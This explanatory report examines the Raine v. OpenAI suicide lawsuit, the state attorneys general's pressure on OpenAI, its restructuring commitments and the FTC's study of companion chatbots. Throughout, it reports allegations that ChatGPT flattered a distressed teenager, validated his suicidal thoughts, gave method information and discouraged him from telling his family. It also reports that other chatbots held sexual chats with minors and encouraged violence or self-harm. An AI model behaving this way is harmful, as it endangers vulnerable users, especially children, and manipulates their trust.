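# Raine v. OpenAI, the FTC inquiry into companion chatbots, and pressure from state attorneys general

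## The Raine lawsuit and the powers of the officials who responded

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, blame the chatbot's design and sued OpenAI, the company that makes it. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Officials were already uneasy about chatbots and children when the parents sued. Within 16 days of the filing, two state attorneys general had cited the death in a letter to OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which oversees consumer protection and competition, had opened a study of companion chatbots. These chatbots simulate human-like conversation and relationships, and the FTC defines the term broadly enough to include general assistants such as ChatGPT.

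Any claim that the lawsuit prompted these officials to act depends on the order of events. On 25 August 2025, a bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about harm to children (the multistate letter). The Raines sued on 26 August. Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, met OpenAI's legal team in Wilmington in early September and sent the company their own letter later that week, on 5 September, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. The FTC's resolution for its study came on 10 September, and the next day the agency announced orders to seven companies, including OpenAI.

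The multistate letter came a day before the lawsuit, so it cannot have been a response. Bonta and Jennings had already been reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plans for months when the lawsuit was filed. The FTC's study formally began after the filing, so the lawsuit may have influenced it, but the dates don't prove that it did.

### What the Raines allege

The parents filed the lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court (case number CGC-25-628528). *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) names as defendants OpenAI's nonprofit parent, two of its subsidiaries, its chief executive Sam Altman, and up to 20 employees and investors whose names the parents did not yet know. A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit, and filing it does not establish that its allegations are true.

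The complaint contains seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, under which a maker is liable for a defective product even without proof of carelessness. In these, the Raines say that the design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger. Two negligence claims concern the same issues but require proof that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. A wrongful death claim seeks compensation for the parents' own loss, and a survival action pursues the claims that Adam could have brought had he lived. The seventh claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which broadly prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

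The case centers on GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT that OpenAI released in May 2024. The Raines allege that OpenAI built it to foster psychological dependency. They point to a memory feature that carried intimate details from one conversation to the next, mannerisms that imitated human empathy, a tendency to flatter and agree with the user (sycophancy), prompts that kept conversations going, and constant availability. They also allege that Altman moved the launch forward to compete with Google and others, overruling safety staff's objections and cutting months of testing.

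According to his parents, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and by late autumn was confiding in it about anxiety and thoughts of suicide. They allege that its replies validated those thoughts, supplied information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see the danger he was in, and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline and never stopped the conversations. The parents concede that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources, a point that matters for OpenAI's defense, though they call those resources perfunctory.

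The Unfair Competition Law claim is where the private suit comes closest to what a regulator might do. To show unlawful conduct, the Raines invoke a California criminal statute against encouraging suicide and the state's licensing rules for psychotherapy. To show deception, they say OpenAI marketed GPT-4o as safe while knowing that its safeguards routinely failed. Besides a refund of Adam's subscription fees, they want an injunction that would require:

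- age verification for all users, with parental consent and parental controls for minors;
- an automatic end to conversations about self-harm or suicide methods, and refusals that users cannot get around;
- notice to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts;
- clear warnings about psychological dependency, and no marketing to minors without safety disclosures;
- quarterly compliance audits by an independent monitor.

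On the other claims, they seek damages, including punitive damages, in amounts to be determined at trial. The family has since filed the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, with the same case number and defendants.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Its lawyers called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT caused it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported their argument that the full chat history shows ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They also wrote that he had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that his cries for help to people around him had gone unanswered.

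1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* describes the other defenses in more detail. OpenAI attributes any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. It cites terms of use that bar people under 18 from using the chatbot without a parent's consent and forbid all users to use it for self-harm or bypass its safeguards. The terms also limit OpenAI's liability through a clause in which users accept that they rely on the chatbot at their own risk. The company also blames others for failing to respond to signs of distress, and it says GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release.

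It also invokes Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal statute that largely shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. Whether Section 230 covers chatbots is unsettled. The defense faces an obvious difficulty because OpenAI's own model, not another user, produced the text at issue in this case.

Much of OpenAI's answer does not directly contradict the complaint. ChatGPT could have pointed Adam to help more than 100 times and also given him the replies his parents quote. The parties disagree about whether those referrals were adequate, whether OpenAI should have foreseen how a distressed teenager would use the product, and what caused the death. On the terms of use, the Raines had already pleaded that Adam used GPT-4o in a reasonably foreseeable way. Their lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the answer "disturbing" and said Adam had engaged with ChatGPT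 in the very way OpenAI programmed it to act.

The transcripts would settle some of these questions. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint quotes selected portions of the chats without needed context, and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In an update of 17 December, it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

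### Where the case stands

The Raine suit is now one of 12 coordinated cases. Coordination is a California procedure that puts similar lawsuits from different counties before a single judge. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven newer suits asked for eight cases, including Raine, to be coordinated. Their lawyers included Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy and litigation group that had signed the original Raine complaint. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition and added four later cases.

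Murphy stayed all 12 cases, including the Raines' suit, the oldest, until a coordination trial judge was assigned. During the stay, nobody could file discovery motions or pursue challenges to the pleadings. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* confirms that the proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431, is in San Francisco.

The litigation has kept growing. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported from a July hearing that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, and that the litigation might last for years. Four more private suits arrived in October, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected those to join as well. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (Khan,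 2026) described families who were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. The February order set no trial date, and none appears to have been announced for Raine as of early December 2026.

### Three legal powers

The officials who responded in 2025 each acted under a power that does not depend on anyone winning, or even filing, a private lawsuit. These powers differ considerably in what they can force a company to do.

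| Power | What officials can compel | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| State supervision of charities | The charity's records, and testimony about how its directors run it | Court orders that block a transaction, remove directors or recover misused assets |
| State consumer protection law | Documents and testimony, by subpoena, before any lawsuit | Injunctions, refunds, and civil penalties for each violation |
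| FTC study under Section 6(b) | Written reports and answers to specific questions | A public report; fines only for failing to respond |
| FTC enforcement investigation | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony | A settlement or an order to stop; money in narrower circumstances |

Supervision of charities is the least familiar of these powers and, for OpenAI, was the most pressing in 2025. A charity has no shareholders who can sue when its directors stray from its purpose, so American law gives that task to the state attorney general, acting for the public. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a safety mission. It is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, which gave Jennings and Bonta a say that the other attorneys general lacked. They also had unusual leverage because, as WHYY explained, OpenAI was seeking their approval for a recapitalization that would turn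 its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. An attorney general who objects can take a charity to court, and the prospect of a suit can be enough to make the charity accept conditions. But the power covers only charities and their assets, so it gave the two officials no authority over Meta or other ordinary companies that offer chatbots.

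Consumer protection law has a far wider reach. Every state has a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its attorney general can enforce it against any company that does business with the state's residents, wherever the company has its headquarters. The attorney general can sue without an injured client. When the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June 2026, it relied on its authority to enforce Florida's statute "in the public interest". A state also doesn't usually have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case. It can win by showing that a company's statements about safety were likely to mislead consumers.

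These statutes set penalties per violation, so small amounts can add up for a product with millions of users. The total depends mostly on what a court counts as one violation. California's Unfair Competition Law, which the Raines are suing under, allows the attorney general to seek up to $2,500 for each violation. Private plaintiffs cannot seek these penalties. Florida's statute allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation.

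The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets it order companies to report in writing on their business, even when it suspects nobody of breaking the law. It used this power in September 2025. Lennett (2025) noted in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* that the orders allow a broad study without a specific enforcement action. A company that ignores a 6(b) order risks a court order and daily fines, but the study itself does not end in a judgment against anyone.

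In an enforcement investigation, the FTC uses a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena that must concern a possible violation. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. The FTC generally cannot impose civil penalties for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ended the FTC's main way of getting refunds through the federal courts. It can seek penalties when a company violates an earlier FTC order or a specific rule, such as the one on children's online privacy. In 2025 the maximum was just over $53,000 per violation.

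A study can still lead to an enforcement case. Meador (2025), one of the three commissioners who voted for the 6(b) study, supported it in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* as one "not undertaken in service of a specific law enforcement purpose". He added that the Commission should act if later, targeted inquiries showed violations of the law.

### Why citing a complaint does not confirm it

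Meador's statement opens with Adam Raine's death. Its account of the chatbot's replies comes from the complaint, cited in a footnote, and from a *New York Times* article. Meador uses "allegedly" when describing what ChatGPT told Adam and gives as a reason for the study that the answers were "far from clear", so the statement does not endorse the Raines' version.

The caution was warranted, because plaintiffs' lawyers write a complaint to present one side and may include matters that they believe but cannot yet prove. The Raines state that they allege everything beyond their own acts and experiences "upon information and belief". When Bonta and Jennings wrote their letter and Meador published the statement, OpenAI would not file its answer for more than ten weeks. Officials who repeat an allegation at that stage give it authority but add no evidence, however many of them cite the same complaint.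 They can still reasonably act on such material, since asking a company questions requires much less proof than holding it liable.

Some parts of the complaint are less uncertain than others, though. The quotations from the chats can be checked against the transcripts, and OpenAI has publicly objected that they are selective, not that they are invented. The claims about what executives knew, why they hurried the launch and what caused Adam's death depend on inferences that discovery and trial are meant to test. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) similarly urges the public to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and the same caution applies to its own account of the chats.

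## The state attorneys general in 2025: existing law and OpenAI's charitable mission already require safety

The state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August and September 2025 based their demands on existing law. In the multistate letter, 44 of them argued that consumer protection and criminal law already apply to how chatbots interact with children. Eleven days later, Bonta and Jennings argued that OpenAI had a further duty because a charity with a safety mission controls it. The second argument applied only to OpenAI, but OpenAI needed both officials' consent to restructure, and by the end of October it had given them written commitments.

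### The multistate letter

404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* recounted that the *Wall Street Journal* found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would have sexually explicit conversations with children, and that many of the attorneys general complained to Meta in May about chatbots with celebrity personas. In August, Reuters published leaked internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) sent the multistate letter to Meta and its competitors on 25 August. The signatories wrote that they were "uniformly revolted" by rules that allowed flirting with children as young as eight.

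Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, one of the four attorneys general who led the effort, explained why the rules mattered so much in his office's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025). He said a company can fix an algorithm that goes astray, but here the people running a company had authorized the behavior. The Raines, by contrast, allege that OpenAI's design was dangerous and its safeguards failed, not that a written policy permitted the harm.

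The attorneys general cited two earlier lawsuits to show that the problem went beyond Meta. One, against Google, alleged that a highly sexualized chatbot had steered a teenager toward suicide. The other alleged that a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, had suggested that a teenager should kill his parents. Neither lawsuit concerned ChatGPT. OpenAI received the letter, but the attorneys general did not accuse it of anything specific.

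The attorneys general wrote that companies that benefit from children's engagement have "a legal obligation to them as consumers". They argued that conduct that would be unlawful or criminal for a human is not excused just because a machine does it, and that the behavior of Meta's chatbots appeared to violate their states' criminal laws. They also considered the companies best placed to prevent harm, because the companies can immediately see how users interact with their products.

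The attorneys general cited no statute or court decision for any of this. State consumer protection laws are broad enough to make the claim plausible, but a court would still have to decide whether a chatbot's replies to a child are an unfair or deceptive practice. The criminal argument is harder to apply, since most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind and prosecutors would have to show that the company's staff had one. The letter's final warning is to companies that "knowingly harm kids", but a business can generally break consumer protection law without intending to.

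The attorneys general sent the letter before they had a case to bring, and their comparison with social media explains why. They argued that social media platforms had seriously harmed children, partly because government watchdogs had acted too slowly, and that AI could do far more damage. They set no deadline and asked for no documents. The National Association of Attorneys General acknowledged that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action and described it as notice that the officials were watching.

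The letter has 13 addressees. Five specialize in companion or character chatbots: Character Technologies, Replika, Luka, Nomi AI and Chai AI. The other eight are OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity AI. The 13 can fairly be counted as 12 separate companies, since Luka makes Replika. 404 Media counted 11, leaving out Microsoft and Nomi AI. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States* (2025) named 12, leaving out Character Technologies. The letter has 44 signatories, from 42 states and two territories. Accounts such as Townhall's *AGs Push OpenAI for Transparency, Child Safety After Tragic Death* give 45 because they count Bonta twice.

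### The letter to OpenAI's board

Bonta and Jennings addressed their letter of 5 September to Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI pressed on safety after deaths of ChatGPT users*. The Raine lawsuit was then ten days old. They mentioned the suicide of "one young Californian" after prolonged interactions with an OpenAI chatbot. Adam Raine's name does not appear in the passages quoted in news reports or in Bonta's own statement that day, but there is little doubt they meant him, and WHYY linked the passage to the Raines' lawsuit.

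Bonta and Jennings also cited a murder-suicide in Connecticut. According to WJBC, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported a week earlier that ChatGPT allegedly fueled the paranoia of a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself in August. Their concern about ChatGPT therefore extended to adults, though they put particular weight on children.

The two attorneys general concluded that in both cases "whatever safeguards were in place did not work." That goes further than Meador's guarded statement for the FTC six days later, although they, like Meador, were relying on unproven reports. Their conclusion is hard to dispute in the narrow sense that no safeguard prevented either outcome, but it does not establish that better safeguards would have prevented the deaths or that ChatGPT caused them. Miller (2025) quoted the letter's broader judgment that OpenAI and the industry "are not where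 they need to be" on safety.

Bonta and Jennings used OpenAI's charitable mission to connect these deaths to their own authority. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. "Humanity includes children," Bonta said in a statement that Townhall reproduced. The two attorneys general reasoned that a company has to avoid harming people before it can benefit them, so deploying AI safely is part of the charity's legal purpose, which their offices enforce. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone.

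A mission this broad sets no standard for how safe a chatbot must be. Directors normally have wide discretion over how to pursue a charity's purpose. A judge might hesitate to find that a mission to benefit humanity requires parental controls or a rule about self-harm, but Bonta and Jennings did not need to persuade a judge in September 2025.

The attorneys general were already reviewing OpenAI's recapitalization, and their letter reminded the board of this. *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) quotes the letter as saying that the plan "is subject to review" to protect the nonprofit's mission and beneficiaries. The Financial Times interpreted this as a threat to block the plan unless safety improved. The quoted wording is milder, but OpenAI had good reason to take it seriously. *‘Catastrophic’ Stakes* (Ticong, 2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that about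 $19 billion, nearly half of OpenAI's recent funding, depended on the restructuring.

The two officials' requests were fairly general. Delaware Black's *DE Attorney General Joins Scrutiny of OpenAI* reported that they asked for details of OpenAI's current safety practices and governance, and for "immediate remedial action". They also urged the company to "amplify safety" as its talks with their offices continued.

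Bonta did not think existing law was enough. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), he opposed a federal proposal to override state AI laws and joined other attorneys general in arguing that states need to use existing laws and develop new ones. A week after the letter to OpenAI, he had endorsed California's AB 1064, citing the young Californian's death. The bill would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. Singer and colleagues noted that it would have allowed penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, ten times the maximum under California's Unfair Competition Law, and let parents sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October.

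### What OpenAI did in September

On 2 September, three days before the letter, OpenAI announced that parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts, set age-appropriate rules for ChatGPT's behavior, and receive a notification when the system detected that a teenager was in acute distress. The lawsuit, filed a week before the announcement, is a likely cause. The officials' meeting with OpenAI's lawyers that same week may also have contributed.

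Taylor replied on the day of the letter in a statement quoted by the Associated Press (SHOOTonline, 2025). He called the deaths tragedies and said that safety was OpenAI's highest priority and that the company was "fully committed" to addressing the attorneys general's concerns. He did not announce a new measure or accept that OpenAI had broken any duty.

Later in September, Sam Altman met Bonta in person, along with other senior executives including Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products as CEO of Applications. Bonta described the meeting to Bloomberg on 23 September, four weeks after the lawsuit. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* reported that he was "encouraged" because the company had sent its top people, responded to his concerns about children, and seemed to be working urgently on changes. He thought Altman was "authentically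 committed" to addressing the problems.

By then OpenAI was also developing software to predict a user's age. It agreed that teenagers should not have the same standards of privacy and freedom as adults. The public learned of the software after both the lawsuit and the letter, but that timing alone does not show which mattered more or whether OpenAI had planned the software earlier.

These changes covered part of what the Raines were asking a court to order, including parental controls and alerts about distress. Age prediction falls short of the age verification they wanted because it relies on an estimate that can be wrong rather than proof of age. Bonta told Bloomberg that he also wanted OpenAI to verify ages. Neither the September announcement nor Bonta's account of the meeting mentions the family's more intrusive demands, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods and an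 independent monitor.

Bonta's optimism therefore rested mostly on executives' assurances and on features that OpenAI had only recently announced or was still building. He knew the company had another motive, and pointed out that it needed approval for its restructuring. He also mentioned Adam Raine by name, saying that perfection was "impossible" for a product with more than 700 million weekly users, but that Raine's death had been avoidable and OpenAI needed to analyze how it happened.

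### The October agreements

Five weeks after that interview, both officials let the recapitalization proceed. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI's nonprofit on 27 October. Jennings issued her statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring immediately. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists her main conditions, which closely match California's.

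| Subject | What OpenAI accepted | Where the term came from |
|---|---|---|
| Board control | The nonprofit alone appoints the for-profit company's directors, and it can remove them | An aim of Jennings's review, which began in October 2024 |
| Safety and profit | On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | An aim of the same review |
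| Stopping a release | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model even when it meets the risk thresholds for release | A power the committee already had |
| Continuing oversight | Regular meetings with Bonta's office and advance notice of major changes | Supervision of the new structure |
| Teenagers | OpenAI "will continue" to take measures that reduce risks to teens and others | Probably the concerns of September 2025 |

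The nonprofit controls the company's board through a special class of shares called Class N stock. As long as the nonprofit holds these shares, nobody else can appoint the company's directors, and the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell itself. Only the nonprofit's board can give up the shares. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the nonprofit could therefore sell its entire 26% financial stake and still control the company's board.

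The rule about safety and profit is an exception to the balancing that a public benefit corporation's directors ordinarily do. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, is supposed to make that rule effective. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend board meetings and receives the information the directors get. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. This authority is relevant to one of the Raines' central allegations, that Altman overrode safety staff to launch GPT-4o early. According to the memorandum, it comes from a board resolution of September 2024, four months after that launch. The agreements preserved a check on future releases but did not address whether OpenAI had released GPT-4o too soon.

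Under the memorandum, senior company executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a reduction in its own rights. Bonta can hire experts to review such changes at the nonprofit's expense. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes about the memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

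The term on teenagers is a single sentence that names no feature, standard or deadline. OpenAI could therefore redesign parental controls or age prediction, or replace one of them, without clearly breaching the agreement. The verb "continue" also implies that OpenAI's existing measures were an adequate starting point. The Delaware Department of Justice did not mention teenagers in its list of commitments, but Jennings's formal statement probably includes a similar clause, since its numbered paragraphs closely follow California's.

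The history of most of the other terms began before Adam Raine died. The Markup (2025) reported that the consumer group Public Citizen urged both attorneys general to investigate OpenAI after the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, six months before Adam's death. The Delaware Department of Justice says that from the outset she aimed to keep the safety mission above profit, preserve the nonprofit's control, and ensure that the deal treated the nonprofit fairly. In May 2025, three months before the lawsuit and after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI dropped its plan to free the business from nonprofit control.

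The sentence on teenagers is therefore the only term that plausibly originated in the deaths, and the evidence for that is circumstantial. The sentence has no counterpart among the aims of 2024, and it covers the subject Bonta had pressed in September. The deaths may also have made it harder for OpenAI to resist the other safety terms, but the officials have not published a record of the negotiations that would show whether any of those terms became stricter after the Raines sued.

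### Does the nonprofit really have control?

Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, did not believe the new arrangement would restrain the company. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He compared the nonprofit to a corporate foundation that serves its company's interests. Public Citizen had already told the attorneys general that the nonprofit was "little more than a rubber stamp" and should dissolve and give its assets to other charitable work.

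In November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its legal authority to fire Altman, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left. This supports Weissman's doubt about the nonprofit's practical control over the company, but not his claim that the nonprofit had never tried to use that control.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) makes a more detailed case. The campaign, whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee, had opposed the original plan. It saw a basic conflict in the nonprofit and the company having the same directors, apart from Kolter. OpenAI promised that within a year one more director would serve only the nonprofit, but most directors would still sit on both boards and so supervise a company they also direct. If they put the company first, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors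 gives it little control.

The campaign found other weaknesses. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote, which gives directors a reason not to put the mission too far ahead of investors. Some of the committee's powers rest on a resolution that OpenAI has not made public. Part-time directors would also struggle to supervise thousands of employees without their own staff. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could tempt the committee to favor a fast release over a cautious one.

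The scope of the special rule for safety is also unclear. The memorandum applies it to the committee's decisions, but Fortune noted that the company's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security decisions". A decision about a dangerous new model would presumably qualify. But the features at issue in the Raine case, such as a chatbot's memory, flattering tone or tendency to prolong conversations, are closer to ordinary product design, and the company could argue that directors may weigh the risks of those features against growth.

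Even so, Not For Private Gain judged the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit with no control of the business and the attorneys general with almost no oversight of it. Under the agreements, the attorneys general can act if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duties, for example by failing, for commercial reasons, to stop a dangerous release. But they would need evidence of how the board reached its decisions, and much of that evidence would have to come from OpenAI.

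The attorneys general answered the critics mainly by promising to enforce the terms. Bonta said his office would keep "a close eye" on OpenAI's charitable mission and on Californians' safety, and Jennings said hers was "not shy" about going to court. The agreements also partly address the overlap between the boards by requiring directors who serve on both to take annual training on the separate duties they owe to each, but training does not remove the conflict.

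Bonta also kept the right to sue OpenAI on other grounds. In the memorandum, he and the company reserved all their rights in any other litigation, so his promise not to oppose the recapitalization does not prevent a consumer protection case over ChatGPT. The agreements did not bind other states, and some of them went to court in 2026.

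## The Federal Trade Commission: study first, enforce later if warranted

The FTC could compel companies to explain how their chatbots work and what they know about harm to users, but it lacked the leverage over OpenAI that Bonta and Jennings had, because it had no restructuring to approve. On 11 September 2025, six days after the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board, the FTC announced that it had voted 3-0 to issue 6(b) orders to seven companies, namely Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta Platforms (Instagram's owner), OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days from service to respond to 23 numbered requests, called specifications, and required a company official to swear to the answers.

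### Why the commissioners chose a study

One of the commissioners' main worries was that children might trust AI companions too much. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* describes the companions as "designed to communicate like a friend or trusted confidant". Children might therefore reveal sensitive information that companies could sell or exploit. The agency's announcement added that children and teenagers might form relationships with the chatbots.

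The commissioners also knew little about what companies did to prevent harm. Media reports suggested that some had released companions without adequately evaluating or monitoring the effects on children, and the FTC wanted to learn what steps, "if any", they had taken. Meador thought even developers did not fully understand their models. He quoted the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output.

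The commissioners also wanted to give AI "the room to innovate". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said the agency should consider chatbots' effects on children while keeping the United States a global leader in the industry. A study fits both aims because it examines those effects without imposing new rules.

Studying first also takes time, and the FTC might have been justified in opening an enforcement investigation from the start. Meador himself wrote that, according to press reports, some companies may have known about the risk of sexual conversations with minors and not disclosed it. Hiding a known risk from consumers can be a deceptive practice under the law the FTC already enforces.

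### Where Adam Raine appears

Among the documents the FTC published to launch the study, only Meador's statement mentions Adam Raine. It opens with the teenager's death and cites the complaint. Meador called the case "not an outlier" and cited reports about two other companies' chatbots, one on a teenager's suicide and the other on a Nomi AI chatbot that told a user how to kill himself. He also discussed sexual conversations with minors and Meta's leaked rules. He supported the study in light of all "these troubling developments", so the Raine case was one of several reasons.

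*Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025) cites newspaper reports from April and May 2025 about chatbots having sexual conversations with young users, and about employees who may have warned their companies that they were doing too little to protect those users. It does not mention Adam or any suicide. Holyoak also noted that she had already encouraged the Commission to study companion chatbots, in speeches on 22 April and 4 June. The first speech came four months before the Raines sued.

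Neither the resolution nor the press release names Adam. The resolution gives instructions for violent, illegal or physically dangerous acts and indecent role-play with minors as two examples of harmful output. The first could cover what the Raines allege, but the commissioners did not mention suicide. The order mentions it once, in a list of possible safeguards that includes referrals to suicide prevention services.

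This makes it more likely that the lawsuit prompted the study's timing than that it caused the study. The idea was at least four months old, and on 4 September, nine days after the Raines filed, Bloomberg reported that the FTC was planning a review of chatbots focused on privacy, in an article later cited in a U.S. Senate (2025) letter. The staff would also have struggled to draft such a detailed order in the 15 days between the lawsuit and the resolution, unless they had started earlier.

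Still, Holyoak had been asking since April, and the Commission acted only in September. Something may have changed the other commissioners' priorities over the summer. The lawsuit is one possible cause, but so are Reuters' publication of Meta's rules on 14 August and the multistate letter of 25 August. The published documents do not show how much each event mattered.

### What the companies had to report

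The resolution describes companions as technology that simulates "human-like communication and interpersonal relationships". The FTC's order uses a broader definition, which covers any generative AI program that "can simulate human-like communication between the User and the program", for example by offering "emotional support; social, educational, or professional advice or services; or entertainment". The definition therefore applies even if a company never meant its product to be a friend. ChatGPT meets it when helping with homework, which is how Adam's parents say he first used it.

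The specifications fall into these groups:

| Specifications | Subject | What each company must supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | The company | Its ownership, its finances, and how many employees work on safety, AI ethics or user engagement |
| 7 | Revenue and engagement | Monthly revenue and profit for each product, and any plans or features that make chats longer or more frequent |
| 8 | Use by age group | Monthly numbers of users, and how often and how long they chat, including the heaviest users |
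| 9 | Claims to the public | Advertising and disclosures about abilities, risks, privacy and intended audience |
| 10 | Sexual content | How the company decided what to allow, and how common such output is in each age group |
| 11–12 | Testing before release | How the company trained and tested the product, its standards for release, and the safeguards it considered, with reasons for rejecting any |
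| 13–14 | Monitoring after release | How the company detects harm, and which safeguards it tested, adopted, removed or rejected |
| 15–16 | Rules and age checks | How the company enforces its rules, and which methods of checking age it uses or has considered |
| 17 | Complaints and warnings | Monthly counts, copies of complaints without users' identities, and documents about employees' concerns |
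| 18–21 | Research on users | How the company tracks behavior, and its research on harm, engagement and parental controls |
| 22–23 | Data | What personal information the company collects, keeps and shares, plus other documents it used to prepare its answers |

Most of the requests cover the period since January 2022, well before OpenAI released GPT-4o. Many require separate figures for children under 13, teenagers, young adults 18 to 24, and everyone 25 or over. The FTC could therefore compare how much a company earns from teenagers with how long they use its chatbot and how often they complain.

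The requests about rejected safeguards may reveal the most, because a company can truthfully describe every protection it offers without mentioning a better one that it tested and dropped. If its records showed that it dropped a safeguard because it reduced use of the chatbot, the FTC would have a strong lead for a later case. The request for employees' warnings could also show what a company knew before the public did.

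### What the order would reveal about the Raines' allegations

The Raines allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster dependency. Specification 7 would require OpenAI to produce records of features likely to prolong conversations, whether or not it intended that effect. Specification 11 covers the use of memory and chat history, and 19 covers research linking the product to harm or to heavier use. If OpenAI had studied whether flattering replies kept teenagers talking, it would have to produce the results.

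Specifications 12 and 17 would yield the most useful records on the allegation that Altman rushed the launch over safety staff's objections. They require OpenAI to provide its assessments of each substantially different version, the standards it applied, the job title of whoever approved the release, and documents about concerns employees raised over harm to users. The FTC did not directly ask why a company chose a particular launch date, but the rollout plans covered by specification 7 might show the reason.

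The parents also say that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline and never ended the conversations. Specification 21 requires OpenAI to disclose metrics on minors' use, including the signals that trigger a review or intervention. Specification 15 calls for details of each user message that broke the company's rules, including the date, the user's age group and what the company did about it. This is awkward for OpenAI, which argues in court that Adam violated terms that forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. If he did, his messages seem to belong in that list, along with any action OpenAI took at the time.

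OpenAI's defense relies partly on the crisis referrals that ChatGPT gave Adam. The FTC's order treats automatic referrals to suicide prevention services as a safeguard, and specification 14 requires OpenAI to submit the results of any safeguard tests it ran after release. The FTC could therefore learn whether OpenAI ever measured how well these referrals work, which matters more than how many ChatGPT gave.

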